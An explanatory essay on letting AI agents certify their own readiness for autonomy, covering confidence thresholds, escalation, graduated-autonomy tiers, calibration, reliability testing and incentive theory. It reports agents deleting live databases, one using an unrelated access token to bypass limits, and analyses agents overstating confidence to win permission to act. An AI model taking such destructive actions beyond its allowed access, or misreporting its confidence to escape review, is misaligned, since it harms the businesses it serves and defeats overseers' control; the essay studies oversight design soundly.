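# Should an AI agent be allowed to certify its own readiness for more autonomy?

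## What it means for an agent to certify its own readiness

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as running commands or sending messages. Its autonomy is how far it acts without human involvement, not how capable it is. Some developers now let an agent partly determine its own autonomy. The agent estimates how likely an action or task is to succeed, proceeds if the likelihood is high enough, and otherwise leaves the decision to a person. This is a form of self-certification, in which the party being assessed makes the assessment that lets it proceed.

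A coding agent with access to a database has to choose whether to make a change or ask first. On April 24, 2026, an agent in the code editor Cursor, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, faced this choice at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports the account of the founder, Jer Crane. The agent was working in a staging environment, a test version of the software, when it ran into a credential problem. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. The volume held the live database and its backups. The deletion took nine seconds, and Railway's interface required no confirmation.

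*AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) reports that the agent, when asked to explain, wrote that it had assumed the deletion would affect only staging and had not read Railway's documentation. The agent also quoted a standing rule against destructive commands, though that rule was about git, the version-control tool, and this deletion didn't go through git. Railway has since restored the data and added a delay to such deletions. The model generated its explanation after the event, so it is weak evidence of what went on beforehand, and nobody recorded a probability at the time.

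*Act or Escalate?* (2026), a study of how language models choose between acting alone and asking a person, observes that an agent makes a decision about its own autonomy with every tool call, because making the call means choosing not to ask. Handing the decision to a person is called escalation. The agent's self-estimate is its own figure for the chance that it is right, and the threshold is the self-estimate at or above which it may act alone. The study ties the right threshold to the cost of an error relative to the cost of a person's time.

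Escalation need not depend only on a threshold. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a rule under which the agent escalates if its estimate is too low, if the action is irreversible, or if the cost exceeds a set budget. Under that rule, the agent would have had to escalate the PocketOS deletion to a person however sure it was, provided someone had listed volume deletion as irreversible.

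### Three decisions a self-estimate can control

An agent's estimate of its own readiness can determine whether it takes a single action, takes on a whole task, or receives a lasting promotion to a higher level of autonomy. The stakes grow with how long the estimate remains in effect.

GitHub has a single-action design in public preview. Its agents sort issues, which are a software project's bug reports and requests, by labeling them, assigning people or closing them. The agent rates its confidence in each change as high, medium or low, and a repository setting determines which changes take effect at once, according to GitHub's *About rationale, confidence, and approvals for issues*. The default setting applies only high-confidence changes and holds the rest for review. The scheme does not cover pushing code. GitHub describes approvals as a convenience and "not a security control", since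 an agent with permission to edit issues can skip the suggestion step and apply the change directly.

Other designs set numerical thresholds for when an agent may act alone. *Autonomous Edge-Deployed AI Agents for Electric Vehicle Charging Infrastructure Management* (2026) describes a repair agent for charging stations that uses a confidence score. Above 0.90, the agent acts without notice. Between 0.85 and 0.90, it acts and notifies the operator, and between 0.70 and 0.85, it asks for confirmation. Below 0.70, it leaves the repair to people. The designers fitted the score's weights to 2,000 past actions with known outcomes, rather than relying only on the model's own report of how sure it is.

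A fixed threshold applies the same standard to a chat reply and an email to a client. Assuncao (2026), in *Dynamic Confidence Bands per Action Type*, proposes giving each type of action its own pair of limits. The agent acts alone when its confidence estimate is above the upper limit, a person reviews the action in full when the estimate is below the lower limit, and the action gets a quick, time-limited check when the estimate falls in between. After every action the system recomputes both limits from a sliding window of recent outcomes, raising them as failures accumulate and lowering them as successes do. Suppose the limits for chat replies are 0.60 and 0.80. A reply with an estimate of 0.75 gets the quick check. After a month of good outcomes the limits might be 0.50 and 0.70, and the same reply would go out without review. The agent has then gained autonomy over chat replies without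 a person granting it, because the recalculation runs without human intervention. The rule for single actions now also determines when the agent gets more autonomy, so it matters a good deal who or what records an outcome as a success.

In April 2025, Cognition added confidence estimates for whole tasks to its coding agent, Devin. Devin reads a ticket, comments with a plan and open questions, and rates its confidence red, orange or green. The user then decides whether to have Devin attempt the work. A separate default gives the user less control. According to Cognition's *Interactive Planning*, Devin waits thirty seconds for feedback on its plan and then proceeds, unless the user has told it to wait for approval. If the user doesn't respond in that time, Devin has in effect approved its own plan.

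*A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (2024) breaks an agent's self-confidence about a task into five factors: the likely outcome, the quality of its problem-solving method, the quality of its model of the world, the fit between its goals and the user's, and past experience. An outside evaluator still sets the standard of competence that the agent measures itself against.

Designs for lasting promotion rely much less on the agent's own assessment. *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, sets out four tiers, from read-only probation to full access with audits after the fact. Every agent starts at the bottom. A score from 0 to 100 combines accuracy, safety, consistency, compliance and efficiency over the last 50 actions. The top tier begins at 91, but to enter it an agent must hold a score of 96 over the whole window. An agent is demoted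 immediately if its safety falls below a set minimum. The system mainly checks the agent's stated confidence against its record, and it doubles the normal penalty for an overconfident failure. Software outside the agent's own process enforces the tier. This protects only the tools routed through that software, so an agent that found a stray access token, as the PocketOS agent did, could bypass it.

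*The Digital Apprentice* (2026) states, "The agent cannot promote itself." It tracks autonomy separately for each skill. Every increase requires both evidence of competence and a recorded human authorisation, while decreases are automatic. *Soei* (2026) proposes a similar ladder for coding agents, with demotion when, for instance, a model upgrade makes the measurements worse, so a new version can lose autonomy that an earlier one earned.

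### Five levels of autonomy

Describing what an agent might be promoted to requires a scale of autonomy. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines each level by the role left to the user. The last column of the table applies this scale to the database change.

| Level | User's role | How they divide the work | The database change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and directs; the agent helps on request | The user decides on the change and invokes the agent for it |
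| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and act; the user can take over at any point | Either may write it, and the user can edit or finish it |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and seeks the user's expertise and preferences | The agent asks how the user wants the data handled, then proceeds |
| 4 | Approver | The agent involves the user only for blockers, failures and consequential actions | The agent asks for a yes or no if it classes the change as consequential |
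| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything; the user has logs and an emergency off-switch | The agent runs it, and the user can read about it in the log |

Self-certification of individual actions matters most at level 4; at level 5, the agent has nobody to escalate to. At level 4, the user may list in advance which actions need approval, but the agent must recognise for itself when any other action is consequential. Feng and colleagues consider doing this reliably an open problem.

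On one definition, autonomy is the extent to which developers design an agent to work without the user's involvement, a choice separate from the agent's capability. A highly capable agent that must consult its user before each action has little autonomy, while an agent that can only use a calculator but runs all day in the background has a lot. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, concludes from this distinction that capability tests alone cannot measure autonomy. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) argues that the organisation using an agent should allow it no more autonomy than the organisation is prepared to answer for.

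Even a perfectly accurate self-estimate measures only an agent's capability. If an agent correctly puts its chance of success at 95%, that does not settle whether a 5% chance of losing customer records is acceptable. That depends on whose records they are and who will answer for the loss.

### Who does the certifying

In product certification, first-party assessment means that the maker assesses its own product, second-party assessment means that the buyer or user does, and third-party assessment means that a body that is neither does.

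The first party is the company that built the agent, or often two companies. At PocketOS, Cursor supplied the agent and Anthropic supplied the model inside it. The second party is the business that uses the agent, such as PocketOS or a team choosing its GitHub setting. Feng and colleagues name government agencies such as the UK AI Security Institute, nonprofits such as the evaluation group METR, and private companies as possible third parties. Any of these could issue "autonomy certificates" that cap an agent's level of autonomy.

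An agent fits this scheme awkwardly because the maker of a product, such as a boiler, normally signs its declaration, whereas here the product would sign. An agent that clears its own action is closest to a first party, since the maker trained it and shaped how it reports confidence, but its statement and the company's are different evidence. The company can test thousands of runs before release and bears legal and commercial consequences for what it declares. The agent is judging a single case, but it has information about that case that the company will never see. A second AI model supplied by the same company is not a third party, even though it is a separate program, so its review is still the company's own.

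### Calibration and discrimination

Anyone relying on an agent's self-estimates needs to know their calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match observed frequencies. A well-calibrated agent succeeds on 80% of the tasks to which it gives an 80% chance of success. Discrimination is the ability to give higher estimates to successes than to failures. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

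Here are two invented agents that attempt the same ten tasks with the same results.

| Task | Result | Agent A's estimate | Agent B's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Success | 70% | 99% |
| 2 | Success | 70% | 99% |
| 3 | Failure | 70% | 95% |
| 4 | Success | 70% | 99% |
| 5 | Success | 70% | 99% |
| 6 | Failure | 70% | 95% |
| 7 | Success | 70% | 99% |
| 8 | Success | 70% | 99% |
| 9 | Success | 70% | 99% |
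| 10 | Failure | 70% | 95% |

Agent A reports 70% confidence on every task and succeeds on seven in ten, so it is perfectly calibrated. But its confidence doesn't distinguish its successes from its failures. Pairing each of the seven successes with each of the three failures gives 21 pairs, all tied, so its AUROC is 0.5. If the confidence threshold for acting alone is 60%, it acts alone on every task, including the three that fail. If the threshold is 80%, it never acts alone. Any threshold in between gives one of these two results.

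Agent B is badly calibrated. Its estimates average about 98%, but it succeeds only 70% of the time. It still gives every success a higher estimate than every failure (an AUROC of 1), and a threshold of 97% would separate them exactly. Someone who took its estimates at face value and set the threshold at 90% would let all three failures through.

Agent B's fault is easier to fix, because a record of past outcomes shows where to set its threshold. Agent A's can't be fixed that way, because moving limits like Assuncao's would only switch it between asking about everything and asking about nothing. So a vendor who reports good calibration but leaves out discrimination has said little about whether the agent will ask at the right moments.

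### The case for and the case against

The argument for self-certification starts from the number of decisions an agent faces. If every tool call involves deciding whether to act or ask, a person cannot make all of those decisions, and an agent that stopped for each one would save little work. Reviewers are scarce, and GitHub presents its scheme as a way to direct their time to the changes most likely to need a second look. Asking more often can also make each answer less useful, and Feng and colleagues worry about users who become inattentive and approve whatever appears. They also acknowledge that when the material is too complex for the user to follow, intervention may introduce errors that the agent would have avoided.

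An agent has direct access to facts about its own state that a reviewer would have to reconstruct, such as which files it has read, which steps failed and where it filled a gap with an assumption. The PocketOS agent's later explanation consisted largely of such facts, including that it had not read the documentation or checked the scope of the deletion. If the agent had taken these facts into account beforehand, its estimate ought to have been low, and responding to a low estimate would have meant asking a person one question.

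The first objection to this is that an agent may misjudge its readiness through ordinary error. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) examined agents that could send email, run commands and manage files, and concluded that they appeared to lack the self-model needed to recognise reliably when a task exceeded their competence. An agent may also fail to use knowledge it has. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that language models often leave errors in their own output that they correct when the same errors come from outside, a blind spot that averaged 64.5% across the models tested. Those models are now more than a year old, and the gap may well have changed.

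An agent could also estimate its readiness accurately but misreport it out of self-interest. If reporting high confidence gets it permission to act, an agent that training has rewarded for finishing tasks gains by doing so. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) models an agent's private belief and its reported confidence as separate quantities that can differ. Its core results depend only on how the agent's payoff varies with its report, so they apply even if the agent doesn't intend to deceive. The company that sells the agent also has a stake, because an agent that interrupts less is easier to sell.

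An honest agent can still have blind spots. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) proves that if two situations look the same to an agent when it meets them separately, its self-report will be the same in both and so cannot reveal that they differ. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, relays a similar case from a developer's Reddit post. Claude Opus 5, working on a website, gave a migration tool the address of the live database in a setting meant for a disposable copy. The tool wipes the database in that setting before it begins, so it deleted all 22 tables. Minutes later the agent stopped, said that it had destroyed the database, and took the blame. The report was candid, but if the agent had assessed the command before running it, it would have assumed the database was disposable.

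Under the proof's assumptions, the agent can learn of such a blind spot only from an observer that can distinguish the two situations. A second model is the cheapest option, but it may share the blind spot. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites a 2025 analysis of more than 350 language models in which, on one leaderboard, two models that both erred chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. In the other 40% of those cases, their disagreement would reveal that at least one was wrong. But the larger and more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, so replacing a weak reviewer with a strong one may improve judgement while reducing independence.

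## When theory says an agent may act on its own estimate

Suppose an agent is honest, so the chance of success it reports is the one it believes. Call its true chance of being right p. Acting costs nothing if the agent is right and c_w if it is wrong, so the average cost of acting is (1 − p) × c_w. Asking a person costs c_l, the price of that person's time. Acting is at least as cheap as asking when

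p ≥ 1 − c_l/c_w

*Act or Escalate?* uses this rule, and its first theorem is that no other threshold gives a calibrated agent a lower expected cost. If a review costs 5 and an error costs 100, the agent should act when its estimated chance of being right is above 1 − 5/100, or 0.95. At exactly 0.95, acting and asking for review both have an expected cost of 5. The expected cost of acting is 1 at 0.99 and 10 at 0.90, which is twice the cost of a review.

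Chow published the rule in 1970 for classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories and can decline to answer, according to the survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021). *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the rule depends only on which side of the threshold the confidence score falls, so an agent that confuses 0.96 with 0.99 still makes the same decision here. But according to the survey, Chow's rule is no longer appropriate when the confidence scores are inexact estimates, which is always the case for an AI agent.

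### The cost of a biased estimate

In the first theorem, "calibrated" means that the estimate equals the true chance in every case, not just on average over many cases. The second theorem shows that if an agent's estimates are all off by the same amount, expected cost rises as that bias grows in either direction.

If the agent overstates its chance of success by 0.20, it will act whenever its true chance is at least 0.75, even though the threshold is still 0.95. On a task with a true chance of 0.80, it reports a chance of 1.00 and acts, losing 0.20 × 100 = 20 on average, when it would have lost only 5 by asking.

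An agent that understates by 0.20 never reports more than 0.80, so it always asks. That wastes at most one review, or 5, per task. The overconfident agent can waste up to 20 (on a task with a true chance of 0.75), and this maximum grows with the loss from an error. Most of the models in the paper's tests tended towards overconfidence.

In practice, estimation errors vary from case to case. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, proves a bound that allows for this. At the cost-based threshold, the average excess cost is at most the cost of an error times the average gap between the agent's estimate and the best estimate the same evidence would support. A gap of 0.20 and an error cost of 100 give a maximum of 20, as in the example. Shaikh also simulated an agent that sometimes mistakes its failures for successes. When 30% of failing cases looked like successes to the agent, its accuracy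 fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and it escalated 37% of cases instead of 47%.

### What past outcomes can and cannot correct

Applying these costs to the two invented agents from the earlier table shows that a threshold doesn't help without discrimination. At a threshold of 0.95, Agent A, which always reports 70%, asks for review on all ten tasks. The reviews cost 50, the same as if it had no self-estimate. Agent B never reports less than 95%, so it acts on all ten tasks, and its three failures cost 300. If an agent acted on the seven tasks it would get right and asked about the other three, the total cost would be 15.

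An outsider could reduce Agent B's loss to 15 by using past outcomes to move its threshold to 97%. This may not require much data. In Shaikh's simulation, 25 runs with known outcomes were enough to bring the agent's losses within about 1% of the ideal, though the simulated signal separated successes from failures unusually well.

Agent A's AUROC stays at 50 because its reports are all identical and remain so after any correction. In *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026) prove more generally that a correction leaves AUROC unchanged, apart from the treatment of ties, if it never reverses the order of two estimates. Any threshold on the corrected estimates then selects the same cases as some threshold on the originals.

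*The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (2026) notes an exception: a correction that draws on further facts about the case can change the ranking. Someone who knew which commands reached the live database could tell apart two commands that the agent rated the same. But that person would be judging the cases rather than correcting the estimates, and would have to see each case before the agent acts.

### What the rule assumes

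The threshold depends only on how bad an error is relative to a review, and people often pick a threshold without working out the ratio it implies. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests 0.9 for a medical agent and 0.5 for one that summarises content. A threshold of 0.9 implies that a medical error is only ten times as bad as a review. If it is a thousand times as bad, the threshold should be 0.999.

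When nobody can quantify the harm an error would do, one alternative is to limit how often the system may decline to answer, as *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) does for classifiers. A team with time for twenty reviews a day could have its agent submit the twenty actions it is least sure of. The agent must be good at ranking its actions by how likely they are to be wrong, but the team doesn't need to estimate the harm from each error. This doesn't settle whether the errors that get through are tolerable.

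The basic rule also assumes the reviewer is always right. Shaikh drops this assumption for an agent that hands its work to a stronger model instead of a person. If the reviewer is right with probability q, the threshold becomes q − c_l/c_w. A reviewer who is right 98% of the time lowers the threshold in the example from 0.95 to 0.93, because the reviewer can also be wrong.

If some errors go undetected, the record that everyone uses for calibration is wrong. Suppose an agent succeeds on 90% of some class of tasks and half of its failures go unnoticed. The record shows a 95% success rate, which is just high enough for the agent to act alone if each error causes a loss of 100 and asking causes a loss of 5. If the undetected errors are as harmful as the detected ones, the agent's true average loss is 10 per task, twice the loss from asking, but the record shows only 5.

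The rule treats cases one at a time, which is safe only if they are independent. If an agent does 100 tasks, each with a 95% chance of success and a loss of 100 on failure, the expected loss is 500. If the tasks are independent, the actual loss will almost always be below 1,500. If they all rest on one shared assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, the loss will be either nothing or 10,000. The rule gives the same answer in both situations because the average loss is the same, but the difference would matter to a small company. Shared assumptions also weaken the evidence, since 100 successes that depend on one lucky guess are little more informative than one success.

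Finally, the rule is suitable only when the harm from an error is limited. It works by averaging, so it suits an organisation that can absorb an occasional loss and make up for it through the reviews it avoids. As the harm from an error grows, the threshold approaches 1, and checking whether an agent meets it soon becomes impractical.

### How many faultless cases a high threshold needs

An agent that fails at rate x has a (1 − x)^n chance of getting through n independent cases without a failure. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below x requires enough consecutive cases without a failure to bring that chance down to 5% or less. For small x, that takes about 3/x cases. The table keeps the price of a review at 5.

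| Cost of an error | Threshold | Highest acceptable failure rate | Faultless cases needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.95 | 1 in 20 | 59 |
| 1,000 | 0.995 | 1 in 200 | 598 |
| 10,000 | 0.9995 | 1 in 2,000 | about 6,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.999995 | 1 in 200,000 | about 600,000 |

An agent that took 1,000 such actions a day would need about 20 months to handle the 600,000 cases in the last row. Even if it failed at only half the acceptable rate, it would have about a 22% chance of handling them all without a failure. A test that tolerates some failures would need even more cases, about 1.5 million for the same agent according to the formula in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026).

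In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) concluded that no available method could show that complex software met requirements such as fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. They reported test data from a command and control system in which a less than fourfold improvement in the average time between failures took nearly twelve times as much testing. They also noted that a repair can introduce a new fault, so confidence in the repaired program requires another long run without failures. Similarly, after a model update, an agent's earlier record may no longer be good evidence of its reliability.

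Simulation makes it easier to run large numbers of test cases, but Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, wrote that the doubt then shifts to whether the test setup recognises a failure when one occurs. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, model the effect of such doubt on an assessor who begins 75% confident that a system fails at most once in 100,000 uses, but who is not sure that the tests are independent. At first, faultless tests raise the confidence the assessor can justify in a looser limit of one failure in 10,000 uses. Eventually, further faultless tests lower that confidence, because easy tests or a faulty checker would also produce a very long perfect record.

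Aviation offers a partial solution. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) observes that flight tests before certification might amount to 1,000 flights, while the Airbus A320 series had flown more than 62 million. It argues that certification initially needs to justify confidence only in a small fleet's first six months of operation. That fleet's record then supports the next six months of operation with a larger fleet. The same approach would limit the damage from an unproven agent. However, the argument relies on prior engineering evidence that the software may contain no faults at all. Salako and Zhao consider that an unrealistic hope for driving software built on machine learning, and it seems no more realistic for an AI agent.

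### Why irreversible actions need a different rule

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) ranks reversibility as the most important criterion for deciding how far to automate an action, because it "converts an error into a cost". In the formula, c_w becomes the cost of noticing and undoing the error. If that is 20 and a review costs 5, the threshold is 0.75, and eleven faultless cases are enough to support it. If undoing the error costs less than a review, the agent may act at any estimate, because asking is never worthwhile.

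Fewer actions are reversible than one might expect. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for full restoration: a complete record of the earlier state exists, the party responsible can write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. The PocketOS deletion fails the second condition, since the data came back only because Railway restored it. A message to a client fails the third once the client has read it. In the paper's file experiments, restoring a saved copy also erased whatever someone else had written since the copy was made.

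Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes by how reversible they are. Their default gate requires approval for actions in the three least reversible classes, however confident the agent is, and it puts any action it doesn't recognise in the least reversible class. The classification is still rough. Sufi reviewed 148 of the draft labels, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed, and only 75 of the labels matched the reviewed ratings.

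Averaging costs and savings over many actions is not a sensible guide when an error can't be undone. An agent that exactly meets the 0.999995 threshold has about a 63% chance of making at least one million-unit error in 200,000 actions. If that error puts a company out of business, its savings on reviews can't make up for the loss.

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study an agent that tries to maximise its chance of never causing a catastrophe and can ask a mentor what to do. They prove that, in the worst case, the agent must keep asking at a substantial rate forever, or it will almost certainly cause a catastrophe eventually, even if the mentor would always have avoided one. The proof divides the possible situations into many regions, and knowing the right action in one doesn't help the agent find the right action in another.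 An agent that rarely asks has to guess in most regions, and the small risks from those guesses add up.

If the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn and carries over between similar situations, the agent can ask for help less and less often while its total added risk of catastrophe shrinks towards zero. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this result to agents that must also perform well at a task. So theory doesn't rule out independence where mistakes are permanent.

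But apart from some random checks, the agent in these proofs asks for help when its situation is too unlike those in which the mentor has already shown it what to do, not when its estimate of success is low. It would therefore ask in unfamiliar territory even if it were confident, whereas a threshold on estimated success would let it act. The guarantee also improves slowly. If describing a situation takes ten numbers, halving the 2024 paper's bound on the added risk requires roughly two million times as many steps.

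Asking a person still leaves some risk. With a reviewer who is right 99% of the time, Shaikh's formula puts the threshold for a million-unit error just below 0.99, because the reviewer's mistakes now account for most of the risk. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends more evidence and more independent review before actions that are harder to repair. By this arithmetic, it is better to make the action repairable first, where possible. Railway does this by delaying deletions. During the delay, someone can still cancel a mistaken deletion, and the only loss is then the effort of cancelling it.

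## What theory says of a certifier who gains from a yes

The threshold rule assumed that an agent reports its true estimate of the chance of success. An agent that gains from acting may benefit from overstating that chance. Economists and computer scientists have long studied this problem in human experts, and their results apply to an AI agent if its training has given it something that works like a payoff.

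### Paying for an accurate forecast

A scoring rule scores a forecast against what then happens. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if forecasters maximise their expected score by reporting what they believe, and strictly proper if every other report gives a lower expected score.

One strictly proper rule comes from Glenn Brier, who published it in 1950. In one version the reward is 1 − (c − Y)², where c is the stated chance and Y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. An agent that states 0.9 earns 0.99 if it succeeds and 0.19 if it fails. If its true chance of success is p, its average reward is

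1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)²

The agent's report affects only the last term, which is zero when c equals p. If the true chance is 0.5, the agent scores 0.75 on average by reporting it honestly and 0.59 by stating 0.9. Overstating thus lowers its average score by 0.16, provided the task goes ahead and is scored whatever the agent says.

### When the forecast decides whether the agent acts

Suppose the operator lets the agent act only if it states a chance of success of at least 0.9. If it states less, a person takes over and the agent earns nothing. An agent with a true chance of 0.5 earns 0 if it reports honestly, but 0.59 on average if it states 0.9. Even an agent certain to fail would earn 0.19 by stating 0.9. The scoring rule is the same as before, but an agent that honestly reports a low chance now forfeits its score.

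Rewarding the agent with 0.91 for declining restores its incentive to be honest. If it claims 0.9 and acts, it gets 0.08 more than it would for declining if it succeeds, and 0.72 less if it fails. Because the possible loss is nine times the possible gain, acting gives a higher average reward than declining only if the true chance of success is above 0.9. The table gives the average reward for claiming 0.9, with and without an extra gain of 0.1 that acting brings the agent from another source.

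| True chance of success | Reward for claiming 0.9 and acting | The same, with a further gain of 0.1 | Reward for declining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| 0.7 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| 0.8 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 1.01 | 0.91 |

Without the further gain, the agent never does better by overstating. But every report below 0.9 earns the same 0.91, so the agent has no reason to distinguish a task it would probably fail from one it would probably complete. The operator learns only which side of the threshold the task falls on, which is enough to run the gate but not to decide which declined tasks most need a reviewer's time.

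The payment also leaves the agent little reason to act. When its true chance of success is 0.95, acting honestly earns about 0.95, only 0.04 more than declining. If the drawbacks of doing the task outweigh that gain for the agent, it will hand over work it could have done well.

*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives an example in which an expert gains by steering the choice. A company will invest in solar or wind energy, whichever looks more likely to be profitable. The current forecast gives solar a two-thirds chance of profit and wind two-fifths. An expert agrees about wind but believes that solar's chance is only one-third. The company pays the expert for improving the forecast, but only for the option it chooses, since it never sees how the other would have turned out. If the expert is honest, the company picks wind and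 pays nothing, because the expert has not improved the forecast for wind. If the expert claims that wind has no chance, the company picks solar, the worse investment, and the expert expects to earn 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast.

Othman and Sandholm had already shown in 2010 that a decision maker who always picks an action with certainty cannot give an expert a strict incentive to be honest about all the options. Chen and colleagues prove that, in a market with many experts, such an incentive requires every action to have some chance of being taken. The decision maker can then divide each score by the chance that the action would be taken. They compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question per exam. Students will prepare evenly only if any question might be graded and the less likely ones count for more.

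An operator could do this by letting the agent attempt a random one in twenty of the tasks it doubts it can complete, and multiplying the reward for those by twenty. On average, the agent then receives the ordinary Brier reward for every report, high or low, so it does best by reporting honestly. This is feasible in a test environment, but for irreversible actions it would mean deliberately going ahead with some of the cases most likely to end badly.

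*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) avoids the random choice by using at least two predictors in a zero-sum contest, where one's gain is the other's loss. Each predictor then has a strict incentive to be honest about every action. However, the decision maker has to favour actions on which the predictions differ, so small errors in the predictions can change the choice. The contest also stops being zero-sum if both predictors gain whenever the agent acts, as two models from the same vendor might.

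Another approach gives the expert a share of the result. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer consider an expert who recommends an action and predicts its outcome. An expert paid by Brier's rule prefers a bad action with a certain outcome to a good action with an uncertain one, because the certain outcome is easier to predict. Likewise, an agent that could choose its own tasks would earn the full reward of 1 by choosing an impossible task and predicting failure. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that the only payment schemes that avoid such incentives amount to giving or selling the expert shares in the decision maker's payoff.

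In terms of the threshold rule, the agent would bear a fixed fraction of the operator's costs. If a review costs 10 and an error costs 100, an agent with a one per cent share loses 0.1 when it asks for a review and 1 when it fails. It then does better by acting only when its probability of success is above 0.9, which is also the operator's threshold. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (2024) sets out the general principle that the payoff from acting on a forecast is a proper scoring rule. But the agent shares only in costs that someone records. If half the failures go unnoticed, its expected loss from a failure drops to 0.5, and its threshold falls to 0.8.

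### A stake that nobody has measured

All these schemes assume that the agent gains nothing from acting beyond what the operator pays it. The third column of the table shows the effect of a further gain of 0.1. The agent overstates its chance whenever the true figure is above 0.775. At 0.8, the operator loses an average of 20 if the agent acts, against 10 for a review. A further gain of 0.72 or more would lead the agent to claim 0.9 on practically every task. The random scheme is even more fragile, because a small exaggeration lowers the agent's expected pay very little under Brier's rule. With the same gain of 0.1, the agent overstates its chance whenever the true figure is above about 0.59.

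If the operator knows the size of the gain, it can correct for it by adding that amount to the payment for declining, which brings the payment to 1.01. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) works out the general case. In its example, a mayor asks a weather forecaster who is related to the owner of a banquet hall whether to hold a ceremony in the hall or in the park. The mayor can restore honesty with a payment that offsets what the forecaster gains from each decision, but has to know those gains. If the mayor knows them only roughly, the forecaster may not be honest, though Boutilier derives limits on how far the forecaster will stray from an honest report and how much the mayor can lose.

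Overestimating the gain also does harm. If the operator sets the reward for declining at 1.01 and the agent has no outside gain, the agent will never act, because acting earns it only 1 even when success is certain.

Raising all the rewards makes the outside gain matter less. If the operator multiplies them by ten, a gain of 0.1 moves the point at which overstating becomes worthwhile from 0.775 to about 0.89, but no multiple moves it all the way to 0.9. Wüthrich, York and Parkes (2023), in *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives*, prove a general version of this. When advisers have a stake in a decision, no finite budget can guarantee that the decision will match the one honest reports would produce. The worst-case distortion grows at least in proportion to the advisers' total stake divided by the budget, and it is larger when the decision is more sensitive to the reports.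 A threshold is very sensitive, since reports of 0.89 and 0.90 lead to opposite decisions.

In one of their examples, a city decides how much to spend on flood barriers from the average of several experts' forecasts, and consulting more experts reduces the distortion. But that result assumes the total stake is fixed. If each added expert brings an equal stake, the total grows in proportion to the number of experts and the benefit disappears. Polling ten copies of an agent that gains from acting would therefore not help.

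### What an unverified statement can convey

Often the operator doesn't reward accuracy and just reads what the agent says. Economists call this cheap talk: statements that the speaker loses nothing by making and that the listener can't check. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) describes a job candidate, Sally, whose employer has one demanding job and one undemanding one. If Sally would enjoy only the job that suits her ability, she has no reason to lie about it, and the employer can believe her. If she wants the demanding job whatever her ability, the employer learns nothing from her word, because she would say the same thing either way. An agent that gains from every action it takes, successful or not, is in the second position.

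Between these extremes, a better-informed party whose interests differ somewhat from the listener's will reveal only a range in which the truth lies, as *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows. The closer their interests, the more the informed party can convey.

For example, suppose an operator grants autonomy on a scale from 0 to 1 and wants it to equal the agent's ability, while the agent always wants 0.05 more. All abilities are equally likely beforehand, and each side's loss is the square of the distance between the autonomy granted and what it wants. The agent can credibly send at most three messages, meaning that its ability is below 0.13, between 0.13 and 0.47, or above 0.47. The operator responds with the midpoint of the range: 0.07, 0.30 or 0.73. An agent with an ability of 0.45 would like 0.50. It truthfully reports the middle range because 0.30 is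 closer to 0.50 than the 0.73 it would get by claiming the top range.

Even with so small a difference in interests, the agent can say nothing that would convince the operator that its ability is above 0.9. If it wanted 0.25 more than its ability justified, it could convey nothing about its ability.

Lipnowski and Ravid (2020), in *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives*, find that speakers whose preferences don't depend on the truth can still gain credibility by blurring the information that favours them. This helps little when the decision is a plain yes or no, because the agent would always send whichever message was more likely to bring a yes.

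The operator can do better by asking for statements it can check. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models in which a party can withhold information but can't lie about it. A stated chance of 0.95 is cheap talk on any single occasion. A log can show whether the agent opened the documentation before deleting a volume, if the agent can't edit the log. If the operator sends the case to a person whenever evidence is missing, the agent gains nothing by withholding it.

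### Inspection and penalties

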